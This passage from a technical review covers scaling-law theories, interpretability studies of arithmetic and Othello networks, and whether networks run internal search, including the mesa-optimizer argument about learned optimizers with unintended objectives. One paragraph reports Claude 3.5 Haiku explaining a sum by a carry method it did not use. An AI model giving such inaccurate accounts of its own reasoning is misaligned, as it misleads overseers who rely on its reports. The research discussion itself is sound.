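*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, also by Brill, treats discrete skills and smooth manifolds as two states of the same data. It borrows from *percolation theory*, the branch of physics that studies clusters formed by random links. The paper represents every possible input as a point on a grid with many dimensions, and links two neighbouring points if the same function gives the right answer for both. Brill models these links as random, each present with probability p, arguing that a general-purpose learner has no built-in knowledge of how the format of its inputs relates to their meaning.

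At low p, the links form many separate clusters. Above a critical value p_c, one giant cluster spans the grid, and a network then has to learn one function on one connected surface, as in the manifold theory. At p_c, there are clusters of all sizes, and on a grid with more than six dimensions the number of clusters with s points falls as s^(−5/2). Brill treats each cluster as a quantum, ranks the clusters by size and obtains use frequencies proportional to k^(−2), so α = 1.

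The ranking step looks doubtful. If the number of clusters of size s falls as s^(−5/2), the number larger than s falls as s^(−3/2), and the k-th largest has a size proportional to k^(−2/3). Brill instead uses the share of points that lie in clusters larger than s, which falls as s^(−1/2), and this is where k^(−2) comes from. With k^(−2/3), the frequencies of an endless list would have no finite sum, and the derivation of a power law from quanta would fail. (This count is not in the paper.)

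The other half of the theory does not depend on the value of α. Each cluster has an intrinsic dimension of 4, and the network has to fit a function on it. If the network spends n_k units of capacity on cluster k, that cluster contributes

k^-(α+1) × n_k^(−c/4)

to the loss, where c is 2 for a network that fits constants and 4 for one that fits flat pieces. When each function is easy to fit, the loss depends on how many clusters the network has found, and it falls as N^-α. When each is hard to fit, refinement dominates, and the loss falls as N^(−c/4). So a network either has a cluster or lacks it, as with a quantum, but goes on improving at the clusters it has.

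The theory predicts a scaling exponent of 0.5 for data when α = 1 and the functions are easy to fit, but Hoffmann and colleagues measured 0.28. Brill regards the prediction as what an ideal learner could achieve, and concludes that language models could use data somewhat more efficiently. For parameters, the predicted exponent is 1 if capacity grows with the number of parameters and 0.387 if it grows with width, and nobody knows which assumption is right.

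The paper tested these formulas on simulated clusters, not on neural networks. Brill predicted the value at each point from the nearest known point in its cluster. The method received the full map of each cluster and was told which cluster every point belonged to, and it used one fitted constant per cluster. The results matched the formulas over 50 sets of random clusters. They could not reveal a mistake in the ranking, because the simulation grew every cluster outwards from a starting point, which favours large clusters in the same way as the formula does.

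Two later papers extend the model. *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice* (2025) uses it to describe the features that networks learn, and reports qualitative agreement with interpretability findings. Brill and Carlson added a hierarchy in which each cluster splits repeatedly into two smaller ones, and every branch carries a hidden number that affects the answers below it. They trained networks on one cluster of 200,000 points and on a set of 2 million points in many clusters. The networks predicted about as well as a nearest-neighbour method that had access to the full dataset.

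Linear probes recovered the hidden numbers more accurately from the networks' activity than from the raw inputs. But the probes worked about equally well at every layer, which suggests that the networks did not build up the hierarchy step by step. Brill and Carlson did not measure scaling exponents. They acknowledge that their data contain no features composed of other features and the model does not yet cover text.

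### Observations that would separate the accounts

The table gives the predictions when only one resource is scarce. The percolation model's predictions use Brill's value of α and a network that fits flat pieces.

| Account | α_N | α_D | Loss on one example as the network grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization model | α | α/(α+1) | level, then a drop |
| Manifold | 4/d | 4/d | falls gradually |
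| Spectral | α_K | α_K | falls gradually |
| Weak superposition | depends on feature frequencies | no prediction | drops when the network stores the feature |
| Strong superposition | about 0.4 for typical shapes | no prediction | falls gradually |
| Percolation at the threshold | about 1 | 0.5 | a drop, then a gradual fall |

Published exponents have not settled the ratio of α_N to α_D, and the two fits to the experiments of Hoffmann and colleagues support different accounts. The later fit, by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, gives 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data, each with an uncertainty of 0.02. The quantization model would predict 0.26 for data, so equal exponents fit these figures much better.

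Researchers disagree about how to read even a single study. When Michaud and colleagues plotted the exponents measured by Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues, they mostly had the order that the quantization model requires, but Sharma and Kaplan cite work by the same group as showing data exponents that are usually slightly larger than parameter exponents. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) suggests one way such measurements can mislead. In the linear models it analyses, the exponent of the scarce resource always depends on the data, while that of the plentiful resource is 1. A study that does not establish which resource is scarce can therefore measure a mixture of the two exponents.

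Equal exponents would not rule out discrete skills, because the Domino model has discrete skills and predicts equal exponents for steps and parameters. A data exponent reliably below the parameter exponent by the predicted amount would be harder to explain with the manifold and spectral theories.

The manifold, spectral and strong-superposition accounts all imply that networks of the same size but different seeds have similar losses on a given token. The quantization model instead implies that, near the size at which networks learn the token's quantum, some seeds give high loss and others low. Losses on single tokens could be compared across the ten-seed Pythia runs, but the published analysis covers only whole models.

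Michaud and colleagues changed the frequencies of skills in multitask sparse parity, where the skills are discrete by construction. To be informative, the experiment would need to use ordinary text.

The threshold rule gives a specific prediction for it. Suppose researchers oversample rare material, so that the k-th skill appears in the training text with a frequency proportional to k^-(β+1), where β is smaller than α, and then test the networks on ordinary text. The number of skills learned grows as D^(1/(β+1)), and the data exponent rises from α/(α+1) to α/(β+1). With α = 0.34, lowering β from 0.34 to 0.1 would raise it from 0.25 to 0.31. The parameter exponent would stay at 0.34, because the order of the skills has not changed and the network has room for as many as before. (This calculation is not in the paper.)

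Under the manifold theory, neither exponent should change as long as the reweighted text has the same intrinsic dimension. Under strong superposition, the parameter exponent should hardly depend on frequencies. Brill suggests that undersampling large clusters or oversampling small ones might make the loss fall faster than the usual power law, but did not test this. Apparently nobody has run the experiment on language models. It would be difficult, because working out how much to oversample each skill requires a list of the skills in ordinary text, which nobody has.

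## Heuristics and algorithms found inside trained networks

A loss curve cannot show whether a learned skill is a heuristic or a general algorithm. To find out, researchers record the activity of a network's internal parts while it answers a question, change or remove some of those parts, and see how the answers change. Much of this work has studied arithmetic and board games, where researchers know the right answers and have a good idea of the possible procedures.

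### Three tests for a heuristic

Almost any mechanism looks like a narrow rule if one examines a small enough piece of it, so calling something a heuristic requires a test. A part of a network that implements a heuristic should have three properties:

1. It is active on a limited set of inputs that one can describe, such as subtractions with a result between 150 and 180.
2. Its effect is local, so removing it damages the answers on those inputs and hardly changes the others.
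3. It depends little on other parts, and pushes towards the right answer by about the same amount whether or not they are working.

A step in a general algorithm should fail at least the last two. If a network did column addition and lost the ability to carry, it would get almost every sum of two ten-digit numbers wrong. The carry would also be useless without the column totals it corrects.

The third property is the hardest to check. One can remove two parts separately and then together, and see whether the damage from removing both equals the sum of the damage from removing each. The comparison should use the network's *logits*, the raw scores it gives every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. Accuracy can mislead, because the right answer's score may lose most of its lead while remaining the highest.

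### Addition from many small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, four general-purpose language models with no extra training in arithmetic. The prompts covered the four basic operations, for example "226 − 68 =", and used numbers small enough to be single tokens.

To find which components matter for arithmetic, the researchers used *activation patching*. They ran the model on one problem, such as 21 + 17, and saved its internal activity. Then they ran it on 226 − 68, but replaced one component's activity with the saved version. If the answer 158 became less likely and 38 more likely, that component mattered. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) copied the two numbers and the operator to the last position. Blocks of neurons in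 the second half of the network then produced the answer there. Six attention heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, but multiplication needed 20.

When Nikankin and colleagues replaced all activity outside this circuit with its average, the circuit kept 96% of the model's performance. Performance here means the logit of the right answer relative to the highest logit, not the share of problems solved. The 96% is for whole blocks of neurons, so it doesn't show how they work.

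Within those blocks, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough. One neuron in Llama 3 8B activated on subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the logits of numbers in that range. Others responded when an operand left a remainder of 2 after division by 5, when the result had a 6 in the tens place, or when the two operands were equal. Some responded to only one operand and seemed to pass information to later layers. An automatic procedure assigned a neuron to a rule if the rule fitted at least 60% of the prompts that activated the neuron most strongly. It classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation.

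Nikankin and colleagues then tested whether each type of rule mainly affected the prompts that fitted it. When they silenced all the neurons assigned to a rule type, accuracy on prompts that fitted the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, a larger average drop than on prompts that did not fit. They also silenced neurons from all the rules that applied to a given prompt. In Pythia-6.9B, silencing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

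They conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor pure memorisation, but a "bag of heuristics", in which each rule raises the logit of the right answer slightly. This would explain why removing one type of rule does only partial damage. Suppose that each rule multiplies the odds of the right answer by 1.65, and that the odds start at 1 to 100. Ten such rules would give the right answer a probability of 60%, and removing one would lower it to 48%. (These numbers are invented.)

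The evidence is good for the first two properties and weaker for the third. Neurons that feed later layers clearly depend on other parts, and the paper doesn't test whether the effects of different rules add up. Some rules are fairly broad, since a neuron that responds to even first operands is relevant to half of all problems. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the categories themselves, and that models which split numbers into single digits might work differently.

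### Addition by rotation

Small networks trained only on modular addition are the clearest example of the opposite result. Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so with a modulus of 12, 8 + 9 = 5. In 2022, Ziming Liu and colleagues found that one-layer transformers generalise on this task when they represent numbers as points on circles. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues described a procedure, later named the *Clock* algorithm, that such a network could use to add these numbers (both described in Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*).

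On a clock with 12 hours, each hour is a turn of 30 degrees. The number 8 is at 240° and 9 is at 270°. Together they make 510°, which is one full turn plus 150°, the position of 5. A network can add two angles, A and B, without ever representing the angles themselves, because

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The same few operations work for every pair of numbers, with no separate rule for wrapping around, so this is a general algorithm in the sense used here. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that some small transformers use a different procedure, which they called *Pizza*.

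Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for the Clock algorithm in ordinary language models. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of them right, respectively. The researchers found that a model's internal state for a number is close to a *helix*, made up of a straight line and four circles. Positions on the circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, so the circle that repeats every 10 numbers gives the last digit, and the one that repeats every 2 shows whether the number is odd or even.

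One test of whether GPT-J uses the helix replaced the state for the first number with a reconstruction from the helix formula. At the best layer, the reconstruction restored 86% as much of the right answer's logit as the original state did, compared with 37% for an ordinary polynomial with the same number of terms. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the two helices to the last position, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

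However, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find where the network multiplies the sines and cosines, and they note that Nanda and colleagues couldn't isolate this step in their small networks either. The evidence is therefore better for the algorithm's inputs and outputs than for the multiplication that would connect them. Kantamneni and Tegmark also say that a model may use other methods at the same time as the Clock algorithm, and that the helix for the sum explains less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

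### One sum under four accounts

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found that several models divide arithmetic in a more familiar way, by digit, with separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. They tested these groups by swapping activity between problems. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773. If only the units group's activity is taken from the second problem, the model should answer 573. Llama 3 8B switched to the intended answer in 51% of trials for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The groups were large. On average, 60% of the neurons in a layer belonged to one of them, so this result is much less specific than finding a rule in a single neuron.

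They contrast their account with a 2025 analysis of Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, which found that the model computes the rough size of a sum along one path and its last digit along another. When the model adds 36 and 59, the first path combines "near 36" and "near 60" to get a result near 92. The second has memorised that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described adding the units, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had learned to give explanations from text written by people, which gave it no insight into its own procedure.

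The table shows how each account would get from 36 + 59 to 95. The first account's rules are examples of the types the paper found, not neurons it identified for this sum.

| Account | Intermediate results | How they give 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | The result is between 90 and 120, it ends in 5, and its tens digit is 9 | 95 is the only number that all three rules promote |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Period 10: 216° + 324° = 180°, so the sum ends in 5. Period 100: 129.6° + 212.4° = 342°, so its last two digits are 95 | The circles fit 95 and 195, and the straight line rules out 195 |
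| Claude 3.5 Haiku | The result is near 92 and ends in 5 | 95 is the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 |
| Baeumel and colleagues | Units: 6 + 9 gives 5. Tens: 3 + 5 gives 8 | A carry has to turn the 8 into a 9 |

All four accounts give the last digit exactly, but only the fourth needs a separate carry. In the circular account, the position on the circle with period 100 already reflects both digits of both numbers. Baeumel and colleagues excluded sums with carries from their main experiments, but concluded from a supplementary experiment that the same mechanisms handle them.

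Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found that language models predict carries with a heuristic that looks only one digit ahead. A model that writes the answer to 147 + 255 from left to right must decide whether the first digit is 3 or 4. The tens digits add up to 9, so the answer depends on the units, which are two places ahead. The heuristic usually works for sums of two numbers, because two random digits add up to 9 only one time in ten. It fails for sums of several numbers, where carries are more complicated.

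### One neuron, two descriptions

The first two accounts in the table may describe some of the same neurons. A neuron that responds to 2, 7, 12, 17 and so on follows a narrow rule, since it doesn't respond to four fifths of all numbers. But its activity is also a wave with a period of 5, which is how Kantamneni and Tegmark describe neurons. Five such neurons, one for each remainder, would cover every number. Whether a network has a bag of heuristics or an algorithm then depends on whether the set of neurons is complete and how the neurons work together.

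*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August, along with similar questions about weekdays and hours. The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, rather than rotating six steps around the circle on which it represents months.

The evidence comes from moving internal states between tasks. Inserting the state from "6 + 8 =" into an unrelated question about months tended to make the model answer February. Inserting the state from a month question into an ordinary sum tended to make it give the number, such as 14. Even when the model got the month question wrong, its internal state contained the right sum in 63% of cases. For example, it answers incorrectly when asked for the month twenty months after October, but its internal state contains the sum,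 30.

The researchers traced the addition to 28 neurons in a single layer, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. Silencing them reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while silencing all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group computes the sum on its own circle. Almost all the neurons that matter for months, weekdays and hours are among these 28.

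Taken one at a time, many of these neurons look like heuristics. One of the two neurons in the period-2 group is active when an even and an odd number make an odd sum, and the other when two even numbers make an even sum. But when the researchers silenced both, the model became less certain about neighbouring answers, and probability moved to numbers of the wrong parity. A circle with a period of 100 places 94, 95 and 96 very close together, and the parity neurons help to separate them. They therefore sharpen answers across the whole range of sums rather than handle a special case. Neurons in the other groups also depend on one another. Each pushes the network's state in a fixed direction on the group's circle, and only the combined push points to the right sum. These neurons fail the third test, and the parity neurons arguably fail the second. Although each neuron is specialised, together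 they look more like a general procedure.

The result also shows that whether an effect is local depends on which tasks one checks. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) summarises earlier work in which removing arithmetic neurons severely damaged arithmetic but left many other abilities comparatively intact. Checking only unrelated abilities would suggest that those neurons are narrow, but adding questions about months might change that conclusion.

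The evidence for a general procedure has several gaps. The study covers one model and doesn't explain how the model converts 14 to February. That step is unreliable. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), the same model got every month question right when the sum was at most 12, but only 36.3% of all questions, which had sums up to 96. Moving the model's state around the circles changed its answers only when the researchers also made the circles much larger than normal. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account from the company behind much of the work, calls the story compelling but incomplete for this reason.

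### Local rules for a board game

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares, in which a move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's pieces between two of the player's own. Othello-GPT is a transformer with 8 layers and 25 million parameters that learned to predict legal moves from the move lists of random legal games, without being given the board or the rules. Earlier work found that linear probes can read the state of every square from the network's internal activity, and that editing this internal board changes the predicted moves to match. These experiments showed that the network tracks the board, but not how it does so.

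Nikankin and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found many heuristics in this network. One is a rule for inferring who owns a piece. If the latest move is at A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This rule is sometimes wrong, because B4 or C4 may belong to the player, and later layers then correct the mistake. Some neurons respond mainly to the number of moves so far, which helps because corner squares cannot be legal moves at the start of a game but are more likely to be legal later.

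The strongest evidence concerns how the network chooses legal moves. There are 1,036 arrangements of pieces along a line that make some move legal. The researchers looked for neurons that are active exactly when one of a few such arrangements is on the board, and found 610 that did so almost perfectly across 60,000 positions. Such neurons in three layers covered 75% of the arrangements. Under a looser standard, neurons covered 91%.

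Silencing one of these detectors in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its own square by 1.5% on average and changed that of other squares by only 0.03%. Silencing similar neurons in the last layer had the opposite effect, making their square about 15% more likely. The detectors pass the first two tests well. The rules for who owns a piece do worse on the third, since the network depends on later rules to correct earlier ones.

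The researchers called this an interim report and said they could not rule out a single succinct algorithm operating alongside the rules. They planned a much stronger test, rebuilding the network by hand from the rules they had found, to show whether the rules are enough.

Readers of the study also objected that an algorithm might look exactly like this when it runs in parallel. A person tracks the board by updating it after each move, up to 60 times. A network with 8 layers can't do this, so it has to process all the moves at once. A short program that checked every square for every arrangement simultaneously would amount to about a thousand local detectors. Those detectors would still come from one short rule, so the question is whether the network's set is complete and regular. It is fairly close, but about a quarter of the arrangements lack a strict detector in the three layers, and the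 network makes an illegal move its top choice about once in 10,000 positions, which a short program would never do.

### What a quantum is in these networks

Michaud and colleagues allow a quantum to be anything from a stored fact to an algorithm, and these studies include examples of both. A small network that learns the Clock algorithm solves every problem in its task with that one skill. Such networks are also known for grokking, the delayed jump from memorising to solving new problems, so they fit the idea of an all-or-nothing quantum quite well.

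If each rule in Nikankin and colleagues' account is a quantum, then every sum is polygenic, because it draws on many rules, and accuracy should improve gradually as the network adds them. They followed Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000 to the end of training at step 143,000 and found that the final set of rules built up steadily, with no sign that it replaced an earlier mechanism. But they examined the model only every 10,000 steps, too rarely to show whether a single rule appeared in one jump.

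The type of mechanism also affects how often a quantum is used. A rule for results between 150 and 180 applies to only a few sums, while the addition module in Llama 3.1 8B is used for sums, dates and times. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the part that handles numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in citations, where the network must work out the year from a journal's volume number. General procedures should therefore come early in the Q Sequence, if they are as easy to learn as narrow rules.

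General procedures are probably often harder to learn than rules that cover only some cases. Minniti and colleagues' priority rule divides demand by complexity. To use invented numbers, a network following it would learn a rule that serves one sum in 20 before a general procedure that serves every sum but is 50 times as complex. Once the network had enough such rules, the general procedure could reduce the loss only slightly, so there would be less pressure to learn it. This could explain why a large language model might keep using rules where a small network trained on a single task finds an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues similarly suggest that models may overfit to simple strategies they learn early.

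These studies bear on the claim that capable networks consist mostly of heuristics, but they cover only tasks with short, exact rules. For most of what a language model predicts, nobody knows a short procedure that it could be using. Researchers who study how a network processes ordinary text therefore have no candidate algorithm to look for, and are likely to describe what they find as a collection of rules. The studies also don't test the scaling model itself, which applies to both heuristics and general algorithms. Even a network full of heuristics would not confirm the model, because the frequencies of those heuristics might not follow a power law.

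## What the skill models imply about internal search

The studies of arithmetic and board games cannot show whether capable networks run an internal search, because a network could add numbers with narrow rules and still search when it plans. The skill-based account of scaling seems to offer an answer that covers every task at once:

1. Scaling a network adds separate skills to the ones it already has.
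2. Each of these skills is narrow.
3. A capable network is therefore a large collection of heuristics.
4. It therefore does not run one unified internal search.

This chain is a reconstruction. Michaud and colleagues commit only to the first step, and even a post on the forum LessWrong that argues for the third does not assert the fourth.

### The case for a bag of heuristics

That post, *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, defines a heuristic as "a local, interpretable, and simple function" that a network learned from its training data, such as a logical rule, a sum or a lookup. For example, one rule responds to "Michael Jordan" by recording that his occupation is professional basketball player. The post claims that a bag of such rules is a useful model of everything a neural network computes. It also claims, with less confidence, that learning more rules and more ways to combine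 them is enough to reach human-level general AI and go beyond it. On this view, a quantum is either a new heuristic or a new connection between two existing heuristics.

The author accepts that language models may search or plan, but claims that any search would itself consist of heuristics. One example in the post is a dispute over the chess network Leela. Some researchers think the network looks several moves ahead, while others think it has learned common patterns that span several moves. The author is unsure who is right, but expects a set of heuristics to describe the network either way.

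The author admits that this makes the view hard to refute. With a large enough bag, anything breaks down into heuristics, so the hypothesis is "technically consistent with every single hypothesis" about how future systems will behave. The author falls back on a narrower claim, that people will be able to understand the resulting description. A reader replied that this doesn't follow from the hypothesis, since a computer as a whole isn't easy to understand even though each of its logic gates is. The reader suggested adding limits that would let an experiment show the hypothesis to be wrong, for example that each heuristic depends on fewer than five heuristics below it. The author preferred to wait for more empirical work before choosing limits.

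Another reader pointed to tests in which GPT-4 decoded words whose letters had all been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The model did unusually well on shifts of 13, which are by far the most common in text, and this suggests a stored rule for that shift. But it also did better on short shifts than on long ones, which the reader took as a sign of a general procedure that makes occasional errors at each step. The author answered that a rule for moving a letter one place would give the same results if the model could chain it only a limited number of times. The remaining disagreement was mostly about what to call a general algorithm. A rule that handles every letter and every shift is one in the sense used so far, however simple its steps are.

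Michaud and colleagues make a similar comparison in their conclusion, saying that breaking a network into quanta recalls Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind*, which describes minds as made up of individually mindless agents. Minsky was trying to explain human minds, which do plan, so the comparison doesn't support the idea that a network of mindless parts cannot plan.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, whom the post quotes, gives the clearest statement of something like the fourth step. He described systems trained by reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) as a grab bag of heuristics. He expected the heuristics to become more general as systems became more powerful, but thought the systems still "won't decompose naturally into an objective function, a world model, and search". He therefore reaches roughly the fourth step without using quanta, and he expects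 the second step to become less true over time.

### Where the steps fail

The evidence that networks learn separate skills is mixed. They clearly learn parity puzzles one at a time, but the loss on most tokens of ordinary text falls gradually. If language models do not learn separate skills, the skill models give no reason to doubt internal search. That would not be evidence for internal search, though, because rival explanations of scaling are no more about search than the quantization model is.

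The second step needs evidence from outside the quantization model, which specifies how many quanta a network learns and in what order, but not how general they are. Rarely used skills are not necessarily narrow. For example, a method for solving any equation of a certain type is general even if it is needed only once in a billion tokens of text. Studies of the inner workings of networks have found both general and narrow skills.

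Under the model, a unified search that helped with many different predictions should appear early if it is as easy to learn as a narrow rule. With α = 0.083, a quantum used in 1% of all predictions would come about seventh in the Q Sequence, so even a tiny network would have it. Taken literally, the model therefore implies that scaling does not add a widely used search to a network that lacks one, because the quanta it adds late are all rarely used.

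This is probably the best argument the model supports against search arriving late. But a search routine would surely be larger and harder to learn than a rule for placing commas, so it could still arrive late despite very high demand.

The weakest step is inferring that a model does no search because it is a collection of heuristics. A chess program can consist of rules for which moves are legal, rules of thumb for judging a position, and a rule for picking the move with the highest score. Each part is local and simple, but together they generate candidate moves, score them and choose one. Someone who listed the parts but not how they connect would see only heuristics and miss the search.

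The formal version of the theory also leaves this open. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, each quantum takes the outputs of its predecessors as inputs, and the theory does not limit what it does with them. A whole search could be one quantum, or many quanta could each do part of one. The only restriction is that the connections contain no loops, so a search within one pass through the network would have to run its steps in sequence or in parallel, and could not keep repeating them until it found a good answer.

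The word "unified" also matters because a network could contain one search for chess moves and another for routes on a map, with no shared parts or objective. Such a network would search, but it would be wrong to treat it as pursuing one goal.

### Why training might favour search

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, argue that some kinds of training push towards internal search. They call a system that runs such a search an optimizer, and they call a trained network that does so a *mesa-optimizer*. Good results alone do not make something an optimizer. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer because its designer did the searching.

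In the main argument, the work of finding good behaviour is measured in bits, each of which halves the set of policies still under consideration. Reaching a given level of performance takes some minimum number of bits. These can come from training, which tunes the network in advance, or from a search the network performs as it runs. Training effort has to be spread over every situation the network might meet, whereas a search can be devoted entirely to the one at hand.

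Suppose that there are N situations and each needs a completely different policy. (N in this argument is not the number of parameters.) Let P be the total optimization that training supplies, x the number of bits the network supplies by searching, and f(x) the share of P that training must spend to produce a network that can search that well. The optimization applied to each situation is then

(P − f(x)) / N + x

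and training should end up at the x that makes this as large as possible. To see how the balance shifts, take the invented values P = 10,000 and f(x) = x²:

| Number of situations | Bits per situation without search | Best x | Bits per situation from tuning | Total with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

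With ten situations, search is hardly worth having. With 1,000, training does best to spend everything on it.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. For a comparison with quanta, the most important assumption is that each situation needs its own policy. In the quantization model, predictions share skills, and the common skills come up constantly. If 10,000 situations draw on the same 50 heuristics, training does not have to split its effort 10,000 ways. The argument for search is therefore strongest for new situations that share few rules with earlier ones.

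Hubinger and colleagues' other argument is that training tends to favour simple solutions, and a search can be a short description of very complicated behaviour. To solve one long maze, a network could store every turn or learn a general method for finding paths. The general method takes less space if the maze is long enough, so training that strongly favoured short solutions might produce a network that solves every maze after seeing only one. They also suggest that a network that predicts what people do may need to model people's planning, and could reuse the same machinery for its own planning. They make this point about data that people produced, which includes the text language models learn from.

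Hubinger and colleagues also give reasons why search might not develop. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and a search algorithm may need a large part of its machinery in place before it helps at all. Any penalty on running time favours heuristics worked out during training. Some tasks, such as playing tic-tac-toe perfectly, need only simple rules. Developers of many 2019 networks spent far more computation on training them than on running them, and for these networks Hubinger and colleagues thought the likely result was "highly-tuned heuristics". Their case for search in more advanced systems is theoretical. They chose not to give experimental examples, partly because there was no precise general definition of an optimizer to test networks against.

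One of their footnotes weakens the link between search and the worry about unintended objectives. They assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one. So even a proof that language models do not search would leave open whether the models behave as if they had goals.

### When a general routine pays for itself

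The quantization model allows a similar comparison between many narrow skills and one general skill. The calculation below is an illustration and is not in any of the papers.

Suppose a network has room for a million quanta, and α is 0.083, as in the Pythia models. Suppose it could also learn a general routine that does the work of 90,000 quanta it would otherwise lack, which is 1% of the next nine million in the Q Sequence. The routine takes up the room of R ordinary quanta, so the network has to give up its R least used quanta. What is the largest R at which the exchange still lowers the loss?

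Together, the next nine million quanta serve 5.3% of predictions, so the routine would serve 0.053%, or about one prediction in 1,900. The millionth quantum serves only one in 40 million. The routine is therefore worth about 21,000 of the quanta it would replace. In general,

R ≈ c × n × (1 − g^-α) / α

where n is the number of quanta learned, c is the share of the later quanta that the routine covers, and g is how many times longer the list is with those later quanta included. Here c is 0.01, n is 1 million and g is 10.

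| What the routine covers | Break-even size, α = 0.083 | Break-even size, α = 0.34 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% of the next nine million quanta (900 skills) | about 210 quanta | about 160 quanta |
| 1% of the next nine million quanta (90,000 skills) | about 21,000 quanta | about 16,000 quanta |
| 1% of all the quanta not yet learned | about 113,000 quanta | about 29,000 quanta |

The length of the tail matters little unless the routine reaches very far down the list. If the routine also replaced 1% of the million quanta the network already has, it would free the capacity they use too, and the break-even size in the middle row at α = 0.083 would rise from about 21,000 to about 31,000.

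R also grows in proportion to n, so a network with 100 million quanta could devote 2.1 million of them to a routine on the same terms. If a general routine has a fixed size and keeps covering the same share of the next skills on the list, a large enough network will do better with it than without it. This reverses the conclusion that the four steps were meant to establish, because the same list of rare skills that makes a network look like a bag of heuristics also makes it advantageous to replace many of those skills at once.

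But the incentive favors any general procedure, not only search. A procedure for column addition would also replace many rules about particular sums.

The 1% is a guess, and the conclusion depends mostly on it. Many rare skills may be isolated facts, such as the birthplace of a minor poet, which no routine could derive. If most rare skills are facts like these, a general routine may cover almost none of them.

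The calculation also compares only the finished networks, and training may never reach the better one. Under the priority rule in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, a routine with 21,000 times the demand of the millionth quantum would have the same priority if it were also 21,000 times as complex. Complexity here means difficulty of learning, which can grow far faster than size. For instance, the networks trained only on the combined parity puzzle never learned it during the experiment.

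A partly built search may or may not be useful. A routine that generates plans but cannot yet compare them is useless, so gradient descent would not favor building that half first. But a search that looks only one move ahead is already useful in chess, and training could deepen it gradually. The quantization model cannot distinguish these cases because it gives a quantum no value until it is complete.

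A planner also needs knowledge about the things it plans for, and some of that knowledge may be among the rare skills the network would have to give up to make room for the planner. But a planner takes up less new capacity if the network already has the parts it needs. The earlier experiments with trees of puzzles showed that the mix of training data can also determine whether a network builds on such parts or learns each task directly.

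### Search outside the network

All the scaling formulas in the skill-based account describe pretraining, in which a network learns to predict text. Developers now often train the network further with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for producing good answers. This changes how often each skill is useful. Checking and correcting an answer may help with very few predictions in ordinary text, but it could help with most problems in training that rewards correct solutions to hard problems. Published text usually leaves out the failed attempts. The use frequencies from pretraining would then poorly predict what the network learns next, and the power law in those frequencies might not hold at all.

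Language models can also search in the text they write. By 2025, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and others had adopted *reasoning models*, which use extra computation to work through a problem before they answer. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, treat this reasoning as a random walk over a graph of the skills a network learned in training. They extend the earlier theory in which skills come in levels and depend on lower-level skills. From a simplified version of the walk, they derive formulas for the chance of solving a task and the amount of computation needed under several strategies. In *chain of thought*, the model writes one line of reasoning from start to finish. In *best-of-N*, it writes N complete answers and the best is selected. In *tree of thought*, it explores several lines of reasoning and develops some of them further.

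A much simpler calculation than theirs shows why the strategy matters. Suppose a task takes ten steps in a row, the model picks the right skill for each step with a probability of 80%, and it can recognise a mistake perfectly. (The numbers are invented.)

| Strategy | Steps written | Chance of solving the task |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 10 | 11% |
| Ten complete attempts, keeping a correct one if there is one | 100 | 68% |
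| One attempt, with a single retry of any step that fails | about 12 on average | 66% |

The network has the same skills in every row, but success rises from 11% to about two thirds as it uses them differently. An ability can therefore emerge without the network learning a new quantum. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues report that their theory reproduces several patterns from experiments, including accuracy that grows in proportion to the logarithm of the computation used, and abilities that appear with reasoning on tasks where larger models had stopped improving.

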